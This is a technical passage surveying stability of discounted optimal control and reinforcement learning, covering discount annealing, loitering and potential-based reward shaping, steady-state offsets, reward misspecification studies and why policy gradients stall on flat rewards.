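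The theorem also explains why a γ close enough to 1 is often sufficient for stability. Discounting non-negative costs never raises the optimal total, so a constant C that satisfies the theorem's bound for the undiscounted value also satisfies it for every discounted value. Any γ above 1 − 1/C then guarantees stability. On the scalar plant, the undiscounted value is 4.236x², so C is 4.236 and any γ above 0.764 guarantees stability.

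Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, assume a form of detectability for nonlinear plants instead of requiring the stage cost to penalise every error. They prove semiglobal practical stability, which means that for any bounded set of starting states and any small region around the target, there is some γ below 1 for which the optimal controller brings the state from the set into the region. A larger set or a smaller region may require a γ closer to 1. They also prove stronger forms of stability under stronger assumptions.

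Gaitsgory and colleagues' method also covers some stage costs that leave out the error. One of their examples is the scalar plant with the stage cost u² and a hard limit of |x| ≤ 1. Without the limit, the optimal policy is to do nothing. With the limit, doing nothing would take x outside the permitted range, so the optimal policy instead multiplies x by 1/(2γ) at each step. This stabilises the plant for γ between 0.5 and 1, though convergence is slow near 0.5. To analyse such cases, they add λ(x) − γλ(x′) to each stage cost, where λ is a bounded function. In the discounted sum, the added terms cancel except for λ at the starting state, which no policy can change. The optimal policy therefore stays the same, while the modified stage cost can grow with the distance from the target. In this example, λ(x) = −1.5x² makes it grow in this way for γ above 0.4.

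### How suboptimal a policy can be

A useful condition for trained policies also has to allow for the optimality gap. Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, extend the argument in this direction. Any policy's own value function satisfies the same one-step equation, so it falls under the same condition. Its value is the optimal value plus the gap. Let Q(x) be the part of the stage cost that depends only on the state, and suppose that at every state

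- the optimal value is at most C × Q(x),
- the gap is at most δ × Q(x).

If C + δ < 1/(1 − γ), the policy asymptotically stabilises the plant.

On the scalar plant at γ = 0.9, C is 4.16 and 1/(1 − γ) is 10, so δ can be as large as 5.84. A policy can therefore satisfy the condition with a cost up to 2.4 times the optimum. The gain k = 1.1, for example, satisfies it even though its cost is 8.15x², almost twice the optimum, and it reduces x by only 10% per step. The permitted excess falls to about 23% at γ = 0.8 and to zero at γ = 0.75. Heavier discounting therefore reduces the tolerance for learning errors well before it makes the optimal policy unstable.

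The bound on the gap must hold at every state, and it shrinks to zero at the target because Q(x) does. RL normally minimises the average cost over starting states, which is a much weaker requirement. The earlier policy that outputs zero within 0.001 of the target has an almost perfect average cost. But the closer x starts to zero, the longer it keeps doubling before the policy reacts, so for γ above 1/4 the gap divided by x² has no upper limit inside the band, and no δ satisfies the condition.

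A controller can still achieve a weaker form of stability if the error cannot be made arbitrarily small near the target. Gaitsgory, Grüne and Thatcher (2015), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, study the continuous-time version of the value condition with approximately optimal controls. When numerical errors keep the optimality gap from falling below some fixed level, the value settles into a band around zero whose width is proportional to that level, so the controller is practically stable.

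### Stable loops that the value condition misses

The value condition is sufficient for stability but far from necessary. On the scalar plant it requires P < 1/(1 − γ), which holds only for discount factors above 0.75, although the optimal policy stabilises the plant for every γ above 1/3. At γ = 0.75, both sides of the inequality equal 4, so the condition fails, yet x halves at every step.

The condition is stricter than necessary here only because it replaces the actual stage cost with the smallest possible one, which drops the u² term. Restoring that term changes the condition to P < (1 + k²)/(1 − γ), which holds exactly when γ is above 1/3. With one state variable, V falls whenever |x| falls, so requiring V to fall doesn't make the condition too strict.

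With more variables, the state can converge even though V sometimes rises. Zanon and Gros (2021), in *A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC*, re-examine a two-variable example from Gaitsgory and colleagues. The condition with the smallest stage cost guarantees stability for γ above about 0.846. V is a Lyapunov function for γ above about 0.334, and the closed loop is stable from about 0.311. For γ between about 0.311 and 0.334, Zanon and Gros add a quadratic function, computed numerically, to V so that the sum falls at every step even when V does not.

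### A stable plant that optimal control destabilises

So far the plant has been unstable, and the optimal policy has done too little about it. de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give an example in which doing nothing would have been safer:

next x₁ = −0.97x₁ + 2u
next x₂ = 3.88x₁ + 0.97x₂ − u
stage cost = 2x₁² + 3x₂² + 5u²

Without control, both eigenvalues have magnitude 0.97 and the state converges. The stage cost penalises both errors and the input, but the optimal policy still makes the closed loop unstable for discount factors γ from 0.02 to 0.12. At γ = 0.1, the optimal policy from the Riccati equation eventually makes errors grow by about 2% per step.

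When x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, a small positive input u reduces x₂ by u at the next step but adds 2u to x₁, which the plant then feeds into x₂ with a factor of 3.88. With no further input, x₂ is 6.79u higher after two steps than it would have been without u. At γ = 0.1, however, an error two steps ahead counts only a tenth as much as an error one step ahead, so the input still lowers the discounted cost. The policy applies the same kind of input at every step, each time adding to later errors. At γ = 0.2, the later increase in error outweighs the immediate reduction, so the best response to x₂ is a negative input. Below γ = 0.02, the policy hardly acts and the plant converges by itself.

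Raising γ therefore does not always improve stability. Going from 0.01 to 0.05 would make a stable closed loop unstable. Stability is guaranteed in general only when γ is sufficiently close to 1.

De Brusse and colleagues use the example to compare conditions for stability:

| Condition | Discount factors certified |
|---|---|
| V falls at every step, with the control cost included | 0.97 to 1 |
| De Brusse and colleagues' sufficient condition | 0.30 to 1 |
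| De Brusse and colleagues' exact condition | below 0.02 and above 0.12 |

In matrix form, with V = xᵀPx, state weights Q and input weights R, their sufficient condition is that

γ²PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q − (1 − γ)P

be positive definite. The proof does not need V to fall. It supposes that the optimal loop has an eigenvector whose eigenvalue has magnitude 1 or more, and substitutes it into the Riccati equation. The result is a sum that must equal zero but that the condition makes positive, a contradiction. On the scalar plant the condition reduces to 1 + γ²P² − (1 − γ)P > 0, which holds exactly when γ is above 1/3. The exact condition adds a quadratic correction to V, as Zanon and Gros do, and the correction may be negative in some directions.

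Anyone who knows A and B can skip these conditions and compute the closed-loop eigenvalues. De Brusse and colleagues want conditions on the value function V because a learning algorithm may have an estimate of V but no model. Their sufficient condition still requires B, so it only partly meets this need.

### Repairing the controller without changing the discount

When the optimal policy is unstable and γ has to stay fixed, de Brusse and colleagues look for a stabilising policy with a cost close to the optimum. They propose two designs based on convex optimisation. One minimises an upper bound on the cost from a chosen starting state, subject to stability. In the example, the resulting policy's cost was up to 30% above the optimum. The other searches for a stabilising gain as close as possible to the optimal gain, and the resulting cost stayed within 0.1% of the optimum for every γ. They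 found similar results from 16 other starting states.

They also modify policy iteration, a method that alternates between computing a policy's value and improving the policy. Their version starts from a stabilising gain and moves only part of the way towards the improved gain, with a step short enough to keep the closed loop stable. They prove that such a step always exists and that the cost never rises. At γ = 0.1, the value came close to the optimum after about 40 iterations but could not reach it, because the optimal gain lies outside the set of stabilising gains.

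The 0.1% figure is encouraging on cost, but it also shows that the discounted cost barely distinguishes a stable loop from an unstable one. A stabilising gain that is as close as possible to an unstable gain will normally lie near the edge of stability, where errors decay slowly and a small modelling mistake could cause divergence. The scalar plant at γ = 0.25 behaves the same way. Its lowest-cost stabilising gains are just above 1 and cost about 4% more than the optimum, but they barely shrink x. A designer who wants faster decay has to impose it as a separate constraint. All three methods also require a model of the plant.

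### What survives under noise

Suppose a random disturbance with standard deviation 0.1 enters the scalar plant at every step. No policy can hold x at zero, so costs keep accumulating under every policy and the undiscounted total is infinite. Discounting makes the total finite. For linear plants with quadratic costs, additive noise of this kind adds a constant to the value but doesn't change the optimal gain, so the threshold for γ is still 1/3. However, x now fluctuates around the target, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 at γ = 0.9, 0.14 at γ = 0.5 and 0.37 at γ = 0.35.

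The added constant breaks the simple value condition because, at x = 0, the stage cost ℓ is zero but the value is positive, so the value cannot be below ℓ/(1 − γ). The constant also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates out the part of the value that noise makes unavoidable. It assumes that the rest stays bounded as γ approaches 1, and that the stage cost satisfies a version of detectability that accounts for noise.

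Under these and some milder technical assumptions, they prove a property called semiglobal practical recurrence. For any bounded set of starting states and any chosen length of time, the state stays within some bounded region for that long with a probability as close to 1 as desired. If γ is close enough to 1, the state also enters a region around the target within a fixed time, again with high probability. This region grows with the noise and the policy's optimality gap. Applying the two results in turn shows that the state is likely to return to this region later.

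Recurrence is weaker than practical stability, because the state may leave the region and could eventually never return. Moldenhauer and colleagues use an example from earlier work by Grammatico and colleagues, in which a robot walking on random rough ground will eventually fall but keeps returning to certain postures until then. For many machines, a long expected time before failure is the most that anyone could promise. With some additional continuity assumptions, the result also holds despite small errors in the plant model, the measured state and the action.

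### Why designers still use small discount factors

In some problems the discount is part of the task. Gaitsgory and colleagues mention economic models in which consumption now is worth more than consumption later, and Zanon and Gros mention processes that may end at a random time. A designer of a stabilising controller has no such reason, but small discount factors make the computation easier. Costs far in the future hardly matter, so the problem has a finite effective horizon, of about 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Repeated Bellman updates also converge faster. Westenbroek and colleagues cite several studies in which smaller discount factors reduced the amount of data needed, and they warn that problems with large ones can require vast data sets and careful tuning. (Their own proposal, which adds a control Lyapunov function to the cost, aims to make small discount factors safe.)

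Policy gradients give a further reason to discount. Without discounting, a learner that starts at k = 0 on the scalar plant has no gradient to follow. Perdomo and colleagues recount a 2018 proof by Fazel and colleagues that policy gradients reach the best linear policy for the undiscounted problem if the initial policy already stabilises the plant. Finding such an initial policy with policy gradients remained an open problem. Because the method needs a stabilising controller to start, it is of limited use to a designer whose aim is stability.

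A small discount factor removes this obstacle. At γ = 0.2, doing nothing has a cost of 5, and the cost falls as k rises from zero, so the learner has a slope to follow. But the cost is lowest at k = 0.618, which still multiplies x by 1.38 per step, so following the slope leads to an unstable controller.

### Raising the discount factor in stages

Perdomo and colleagues' solution, called *discount annealing*, is to use the wrong answer as the starting point for a harder problem. The algorithm begins with a γ small enough that doing nothing has a finite cost. It runs policy gradients until the policy is nearly optimal for that γ, then raises γ as far as it can while the policy's cost stays finite and moderate. It repeats this until γ reaches 1. On the scalar plant, three stages are enough:

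| γ | Starting gain | Its discounted cost from x = 1 | Best gain at this γ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 0.618 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.618 | 30.7 | 1.281 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1.281 | 5.47 | 1.618 | 0.38 |

The controller from the first stage does not stabilise the plant, but it slows the growth of x from 100% to 38% per step. Its cost is therefore finite for any γ below 1/1.38², or about 0.52, whereas doing nothing has a finite cost only for γ below 0.25, so it is a valid starting point at γ = 0.5. The second stage produces a controller that stabilises the plant. The undiscounted cost of that controller is finite, so the last stage can use γ = 1.

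The jump to 0.5 is slightly larger than the published algorithm would make. Perdomo and colleagues search for a new γ at which the current policy's cost is between 2.5 and 8 times its old value, which here means between about 0.39 and 0.48. A γ too close to the limit of 0.52 would make the cost very large and the gradients hard to estimate. Perdomo and colleagues note that multiples other than 2.5 and 8 would also work.

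The method depends on a known property of linear quadratic control. A policy that is nearly optimal for one discount factor stabilises the corresponding damped plant with some margin, so it also has a finite cost at a slightly larger discount factor. Perdomo and colleagues prove a lower bound on this margin, which guarantees that γ reaches 1 after a finite number of stages. The bound is very loose. For the scalar plant with an initial γ of 0.2, it guarantees only that γ reaches 1 within about 33,000 stages. They also show that the gradients and costs can be approximate, and that the number of simulated runs needed grows only polynomially with the relevant properties of the plant.

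For smooth nonlinear plants, they prove that the final controller stabilises the target from starting states in some neighbourhood of it. The algorithm then needs a simulator that can add the damping artificially, since a physical machine could not. The guarantee depends on completing the last stage, at γ = 1. A designer who stops at an intermediate discount factor because the return looks good or training has become slow could be left with the unstable controller from the first row of the table.

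## Rewards whose best policy does not settle at the target

Even with a discount factor near 1 and a reward that covers every relevant error, the policy with the highest return may keep the system away from the target. A robot may collect more reward by hovering beside its goal than by reaching it. A controller may hold a constant offset because the penalty for the control effort needed to remove it exceeds the reward gained. In both cases, the closed loop can be stable around a point other than the target.

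### When hovering earns more than finishing

Suppose a robot close to its goal can either hover, which earns r per step, or finish, which earns a single bonus B and ends the run. Hovering forever is worth r/(1 − γ), so finishing is better only if

B > r/(1 − γ).

With B = 300 and γ = 0.99, hovering is better than finishing if it earns more than 3 per step. *Loitering* means staying near the goal to collect reward without completing the task. If the robot also earns r per step before finishing, the break-even point doesn't depend on how long finishing takes, because both options give the same rewards until the robot finishes.

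The break-even reward for hovering is 9 per step at γ = 0.97 and only 0.3 at γ = 0.999. A discount factor close to 1 protects stability when the stage cost penalises the error, but if hovering earns a positive reward, any finite bonus eventually becomes too small as γ approaches 1.

A designer can prevent loitering by making every reward before completion zero or negative, but this can give the robot a reason to end the run early if falling also ends it. A robot that receives a reward of −2 per step for the rest of the run has a discounted return of −200 at γ = 0.99. If the penalty for falling is below 200, the robot gets a higher return by falling on purpose.

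Loitering arises when reaching the target stops any further reward. For a pure stabilisation task, the simplest solution is to let the run continue after the robot arrives and make the reward highest at the target. Zhang and colleagues used pendulum rewards of this form.

### Two robot arms that stop short

In *PPO vs. SAC*, Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu (2026) found loitering in a simulated robot intended for work such as removing space debris. The robot has two arms on a fixed base, each with four joints and a gripper, and moves only in a plane. Each gripper must reach its own target with a heading within 15° of the required one. The position tolerance tightens from 2.5 cm on approach to 1 cm for completion. A run ends in success when both arms are within tolerance at the same time, and otherwise stops after 1,000 steps.

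The reward has many terms. In the table, d is a gripper's distance from its target in metres and ψ is its heading error in radians. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the first two rewards grow as the errors shrink.

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Arm outside the position tolerance | 2(1 − tanh 10d) + 0.5e^(−d/0.25)(1 − tanh ψ) per step |
| Arm inside the position tolerance, heading still wrong | 2(1 − tanh 2ψ) per step |
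| Arm finished | no further task reward for that arm |
| One arm finished, the other not | −0.1 per step |
| Finger contact with the target | +1 per arm |
| Fast or jerky motion | −0.16 per step at worst |
| Forearm close to a target | −0.5 per step at worst |
| Arms close to colliding | −0.5 per step at worst |
| Passing time | between −0.005 and −0.015 per step |
| Both arms finished | +300, once |

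Earlier versions of the reward gave smaller bonuses at every step for each completed sub-task. The policy learned to oscillate at the edge of the success zone, collecting these bonuses without finishing, so the single bonus of 300 replaced them.

Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu trained PPO and SAC for 4 million steps with five random seeds each, then tested every policy on 100 runs without exploration.

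| | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 78.6% | 7.4% |
| Final position error | 2.24 cm | 4.68 cm |
| Final heading error | 11.9° | 24.0° |
| Run length | 123 steps | 569 steps |
| Raw return | 347 | 1,424 |

SAC outperformed PPO across all seeds, with success rates of 69% to 85% compared with 1% to 14%. On targets near the edge of the arms' reach, which neither algorithm had seen in training, SAC succeeded in 68.6% of runs and PPO in 2.6%. Yet PPO earned the higher raw return. In about half of the runs, its policies brought both grippers within 5 cm of the targets and kept them hovering there, collecting the reward for being close.

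### What the reward causes and what the algorithm causes

Whether hovering was the best policy depends on the discount factor, which differed between the two algorithms. PPO used γ = 0.99, for which the break-even reward is 3 per step. The first formula in the table gives about 3.9 per step for holding both grippers just outside the 2.5 cm tolerance with perfect headings. The small penalties would reduce this only slightly, so the best policy at γ = 0.99 is probably to hover.

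PPO did not find that policy either. Its return of 1,424 over 569 steps averages 2.5 per step. Even at PPO's own discount factor of γ = 0.99, hovering at that rate is worth about 250, so PPO would have gained more by finishing for the bonus of 300. The run length is hard to reconcile with the stated rules, since a policy that fails in over 90% of runs should average more than 900 steps, but longer runs would make the reward per step even lower.

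SAC used γ = 0.97, which raises the break-even reward to 9 per step. The task terms give at most 5 per step, or 7 if both arms also receive the contact bonus at every step, so the best policy for SAC was to finish the task.

Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu anticipated this objection and retrained PPO with γ = 0.97. Its success rate was 4%, compared with 10% for the same seed at γ = 0.99. When they trained PPO for longer, one run levelled off at 15 to 22% success by 16 million steps, and the best configuration at 50 million steps reached only 1%. Each of these controls used a single seed, so the difference between 4% and 10% means little. But a rate anywhere near 4% at γ = 0.97 is a learning failure, because the best policy for that reward finishes the task.

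The study's explanation is that PPO rarely succeeds by chance and makes little use of its successes because it discards each batch of experience after a few updates. SAC keeps a million past steps in a replay buffer and can learn from the same rare success many times, which lets the value of the bonus spread to earlier states through the critic. This is plausible, but the study did not isolate the effect, because the two algorithms also differed in network size, exploration and the scaling of their inputs and rewards. Varying SAC's buffer would have tested the explanation directly.

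The reward formula may also explain why successes were rare. With PPO's typical heading error of 24°, an arm 2.5 cm from its target earns about 1.8 per step just outside the tolerance and about 0.6 just inside it, because the position reward switches off. If the arm corrects its heading and finishes, its task reward drops to zero, and the robot also loses 0.1 per step until the other arm finishes. Each stage of finishing lowers the immediate reward, and only the final bonus makes up for it. In PPO's runs, when one arm finished, the other failed to finish two-thirds of the time.

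The reward contributed to the failure in two ways. At γ = 0.99, the policy with the highest return probably did not settle at the target, and at both discount factors the reward dropped between hovering and success. At γ = 0.97, SAC got past this drop and PPO did not, so the choice of algorithm mattered there.

### The circling bicycle and potential-based shaping

A robot can also loiter while moving. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a controller to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their experiments, they first rewarded the controller for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and the controller earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

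Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a short loop. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step towards the goal gives an extra 3. A lap with two steps towards the goal and two away from it gives a total reward of 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. Without discounting, enough laps give more reward than reaching the goal.

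Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that cannot cause this. The designer chooses any bounded function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The theorem says that this leaves the set of best policies unchanged.

The term λ(x) − γλ(x′) that Gaitsgory and colleagues add to the stage cost is the same device written as a cost, and the same cancellation proves the theorem. Over the first T steps from s₀, the discounted extra rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Since Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state but not on the policy. Every policy's value therefore changes from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s), and the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen points out that a nearly optimal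 policy also stays within exactly the same margin of the optimum.

On the loop, a suitable potential rises by 3 with each step closer to the goal and falls by 3 with each step away. Without discounting, the extra rewards therefore cancel over a lap, which now has a total reward of −4. With discounting, the extra rewards still give hovering no advantage over going to the goal. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, a robot hovering at distance d collects (1 − γ)d at every step, which gives a discounted total of d over an infinite run. A robot that starts at the same distance and goes to the goal also collects a discounted total of d.

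Runs that end need an extra condition, because the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) can depend on where the run stopped. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual remedy of setting Φ to zero at every terminal state. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Without further assumptions about the plant, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or positive rescaling may alter the best policy. Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes overinterpret this result, since other additions can be harmless on a particular plant.

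Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu also tried a potential-based reward on the two-armed robot, replacing the terms that created an incentive to hover. Success fell from 84% to 54% for SAC and from 10% to 0% for PPO, again with one seed each. The old reward had at least drawn the arms close to their targets, and removing the incentive to hover made learning harder for both algorithms.

### Shaping preserves instability too

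The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so shaping cannot fix a reward whose best policy is unstable. Shaping preserves the whole order of policies, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes.

The scalar plant next x = 2x + u shows how misleading the shaped reward can look. With stage cost x² + u² and γ = 0.2, the best gain is 0.618 and x grows by 38% per step. Suppose a designer adds shaping with Φ(x) = −10x², so that moving closer to zero earns a reward. The stage cost becomes

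u² + 2(next x)² − 9x².

This contains an explicit penalty on the next error, and one might expect a stronger controller. But the value of being at the next state has changed too. The optimal cost was 2.236x² and is now −7.764x², and the discounted difference exactly offsets the new penalty. The best gain is still 0.618. (This Φ has no bound, but the leftover term still vanishes for every linear policy with a finite discounted cost.)

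The designer may forget the γ and reward the plain difference Φ(next x) − Φ(x). This equals the potential-based term plus (1 − γ)Φ(next x), so it adds a cost of 8(next x)² to each step. The best gain rises to about 1.80, and x shrinks by 80% per step. The theorem does not cover this change to the reward, which here stabilises the system. Designers can also shift the optimum deliberately by adding a control Lyapunov function to the cost.

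Potential-based shaping is therefore a remedy for stalled learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that adding shaping rewards produces the same learning updates as adding the potential to the initial Q-values. Bahrpeyma restricts the result to simple methods that store a separate value for each state and action and choose actions using only the differences between Q-values. Within those limits, shaping amounts to giving the learner a better first guess. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which would leave nothing to learn, but a designer who already had that function would have little need for RL.

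### An offset that minimises the cost

*Steady-state error* is the difference from the target that remains after the motion has settled. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) illustrates it with a mobile robot driving up a slope. The robot needs a constant force to balance gravity. If its controller produces force only in proportion to the speed error, there is no force when the error is zero, so the robot climbs more slowly than intended.

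An optimal policy can leave an offset for a related reason. Consider a plant with a constant push of 1 at each step:

next x = 0.5x + u + 1, with stage cost x² + u².

Holding x constant requires u = 0.5x − 1. At the target x = 0 this means u = −1, at a cost of 1 per step. The cost of holding any other x is

x² + (0.5x − 1)² = 1.25x² − x + 1,

which is lowest at x = 0.4. There the input is −0.8 and the cost is 0.8 per step. A small error costs almost nothing, because its square is tiny, while the saving in control effort is proportional to the error. Some offset is therefore always worth having.

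Discounting makes the offset larger because control effort is penalised immediately, while its benefit comes later. The optimal policy settles at x = 0.41 for γ = 0.99, 0.47 for γ = 0.9 and 0.86 for γ = 0.5. The closed loop is stable in all three cases, so a designer who checks only whether the state converges would miss the offset.

The next table gives the best constant operating point for several stage costs, without discounting. The costs are convex and the plant is linear, so no trajectory that varies over time has a lower average cost.

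| Stage cost | Best x | Input u |
|---|---|---|
| x² + u² | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| 10x² + u² | 0.049 | −0.976 |
| \|x\| + \|u\| | 0 | −1 |
| \|x\| + 3\|u\| | 2 | 0 |
| x² + (change in u)² | 0 | −1 |
| x² + u² + z², where z is the running sum of x | 0 | −1 |

Raising the weight on x² shrinks the offset but never removes it. An absolute-value penalty can remove it, because the penalty for a small error is then proportional to the error and can outweigh the reduction in the input penalty. But the outcome depends sharply on the weights, and once the weight on the input exceeds 2, the best policy is to apply no input and leave x at 2. Penalising changes in the input instead of its size removes the offset because a constant input then incurs no penalty, however large it is.

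The last row uses an *integral term*, a cost on accumulated error. If x settled anywhere except zero, the running sum z would grow without limit and so would the cost. The policy also has to observe z, which lets it remove the offset without knowing the size of the push. If the push changes from 1 to 1.5 after training and the closed loop still settles, z must stop changing, which can happen only at x = 0.

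*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) uses this construction to compare learned controllers with a classical one. It adds the accumulated tracking error to the state, computes the optimal linear controller for a quadratic cost on the larger state, and trains the RL algorithms with the negative of that cost as the reward. The cost must give the accumulated error some weight because that sum never decays without control, so leaving it out of the cost would violate detectability.

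### Offsets that come from imperfect learning

A trained controller can miss the target even when the reward's optimum lies exactly on it. In *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, for example, Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024) trained a simulated car to keep a set gap behind another car driving at constant speed. Once the gap is right, the car needs no further acceleration, so removing the error requires no lasting control effort. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method and the predecessor of TD3, and compared it with a numerical optimiser.

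| Reward | Method | Steady-state error |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | optimiser | 0.00000045 m |
| Quadratic | DDPG | 0.27 m |
| Absolute value | optimiser | 0.0000000011 m |
| Absolute value | DDPG | 0.0029 m |
| Quadratic with late errors summed | DDPG | 0.0073 m |
| Quadratic with errors weighted by time | DDPG | 0.0092 m |

Under the quadratic reward, the optimiser's total cost was 9.12 and DDPG's was 9.24, a difference of just over 1%. The offset accounts for even less. Wang and colleagues divide the gap error by 15 m, square it and multiply by one third, so an error of 0.27 m adds about 0.0001 to the cost per step, or 0.065 over a full run of 600 steps. Under their absolute-value reward, the same offset would add 3.6. The quadratic reward has its maximum at the target, but it is so flat there that closing the last 27 cm barely improves the learner's return.

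Wang and colleagues credit Engel and Babuška with finding earlier that quadratic rewards can leave notable steady-state errors and that absolute-value rewards reduce them. Wang's team found the same, but the absolute-value reward also produced large spikes in the rate at which the car's acceleration changed, which passengers would feel as jerks. The two rewards with summed errors kept the motion smoother while removing most of the offset.

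These sums differ from the integral term in classical control. Wang and colleagues add up the size of the error, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. One version starts counting after step 125, when the car should have settled, and the other gives later errors more weight. Counting all errors equally made training slow and sometimes prevented it from converging. The policy observes only the gap error, the relative speed and the car's own acceleration, so it has no access to the sum. Training with this reward makes the policy more precise under the training conditions, but the policy has no memory with which to correct a new constant disturbance, such as a hill.

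Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, put the memory into the controller instead. Their policy has two outputs for each plant input. One acts immediately, and the controller adds it to a running sum of the other. During a lasting disturbance, the sum can supply the constant part of the input while the immediate output returns to zero. They attribute steady-state errors in RL to approximate policies and limited training, and argue that reward design alone cannot remove them. Their reward penalised the square root of the error, which is even steeper near the target than the absolute value, but the standard DDPG controllers still had a noticeable error.

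They trained 550 controllers per method on each of two simulated tasks, controlling the voltage of a small power grid and the currents of an electric motor. In the grid task, the best controller with the running sum had an average steady-state penalty of 0.0273, compared with 0.0528 for the best standard DDPG controller. A conventional proportional-integral (PI) controller, which combines the present error with its running sum, scored 0.0276. The learned controller was barely better than the PI controller once the voltage had settled, but it reacted faster to sudden changes in load.

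Comparing the best of 550 controllers makes both RL methods look better than a typical training run would. Controllers with the running sum varied more between training runs, and on the motor task their median was slightly worse than standard DDPG's. Weber and colleagues tuned the settings only on the grid task, which may partly explain both results.

Integral terms can also misbehave when the actuator reaches its limit, according to *Physical AI*. The error persists, so its sum keeps growing, and the controller may overshoot badly before the sum falls again. Weber and colleagues reduce the sum whenever the requested input exceeds the limit.

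More recent proposals differ mainly in where they put the correction. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) keeps it in the reward by adding a bonus of 0.1/(|e| + 0.05) whenever the error e is within 0.05 of zero. The bonus rises from 1 at the edge of this band to 2 at zero error, so the reward is steep near the target, where a quadratic reward is nearly flat.

*Adviser-Actor-Critic* (2025) changes the goal that the policy receives. If a robot arm stops 2 cm short, one can set the goal 2 cm further away. Suppose moving the goal by 1 cm moves the resting point by b cm. Each correction then multiplies the error by 1 − b, so repeated corrections converge if b is between 0 and 2. For several coupled errors, where the matrix B replaces b, the paper's condition is that every eigenvalue of I − B has magnitude below 1. This ensures that repeated corrections converge,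 but it does not support the paper's stronger claim that each correction reduces the overall error.

*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) deals with a fusion device in which a controller must hold a column of hot plasma at the right height. The paper notes that differences between the training model and the real device can leave a vertical offset even when the controller stabilises the plasma. Its remedy is to give the policy the accumulated error as an extra observation, add a small correction to the policy's voltage, or do both. No reward could correct this offset in advance, because it arises only when the trained policy runs on the real device.

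### Reward misspecification more generally

Loitering and steady-state offsets are cases of a wider problem, in which a designer trains on a *proxy* reward that only partly matches the real goal. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied nine proxies in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They distinguished three kinds of error, all of which also occur in control:

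- **Misweighting** means that the proxy includes the right quantities in the wrong proportions. The plant that settles at x = 0.4 is an example, if the designer cares more about the error than the stage cost implies.
- **Wrong ontology** means that the proxy measures a different quantity for the same idea. The two-armed robot's reward used closeness to the target as a stand-in for progress towards finishing.
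- **Wrong scope** means that the proxy covers only part of the system, as when Zhang and colleagues rewarded a robot arm for the pose of its hand and its elbow kept moving.

Pan and colleagues varied the policy's network size, training length, and the precision of its actions and observations. More capable policies often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective. In one traffic simulation, the true objective was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway with little disruption. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, which kept motorway traffic moving fast but left the car's passengers stuck. Performance on the true objective got worse under five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases the behaviour changed abruptly at some level of capability.

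In most cases the proxy and the true objective had a strong positive correlation, so checking that the two usually rise together offers limited protection. Similarly, the two-armed robot's reward rises as the grippers approach from a distance but drops in the last few centimetres, where the task succeeds or fails.

The robot results do not necessarily contradict the pattern that better learners do more harm. SAC learned more effectively and also succeeded far more often, but it trained at γ = 0.97, where the best policy finishes the task. At γ = 0.99, a sufficiently good learner should discover that holding both grippers just outside the tolerance, with perfect headings, earns more than finishing. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu did not report SAC at that discount factor. If its success rate fell at γ = 0.99 while its discounted return rose above what finishing earns, this would be good evidence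 that the reward caused the failures.

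## Why policy-gradient and actor-critic learning stalls on weak rewards

A reward can be highest for the correct behaviour and still provide little guidance for learning it. At γ = 0.97, the two-armed robot's return was highest when it finished its task, but it almost never finished when trained with PPO.

### When every run earns the same

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, runs the policy and adds up, over all steps t, the terms

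∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) × Gₜ,

where Gₜ is the return from step t onwards and ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the chosen action more likely. Each action therefore gets a push in proportion to the return that followed it.

Suppose the reward is constant outside a small target region, all runs have the same length, and the policy cannot reach the region. Gₜ is then the same number c whatever the action, and the expected push in state s is

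c × Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = c × Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = c × ∇1 = 0.

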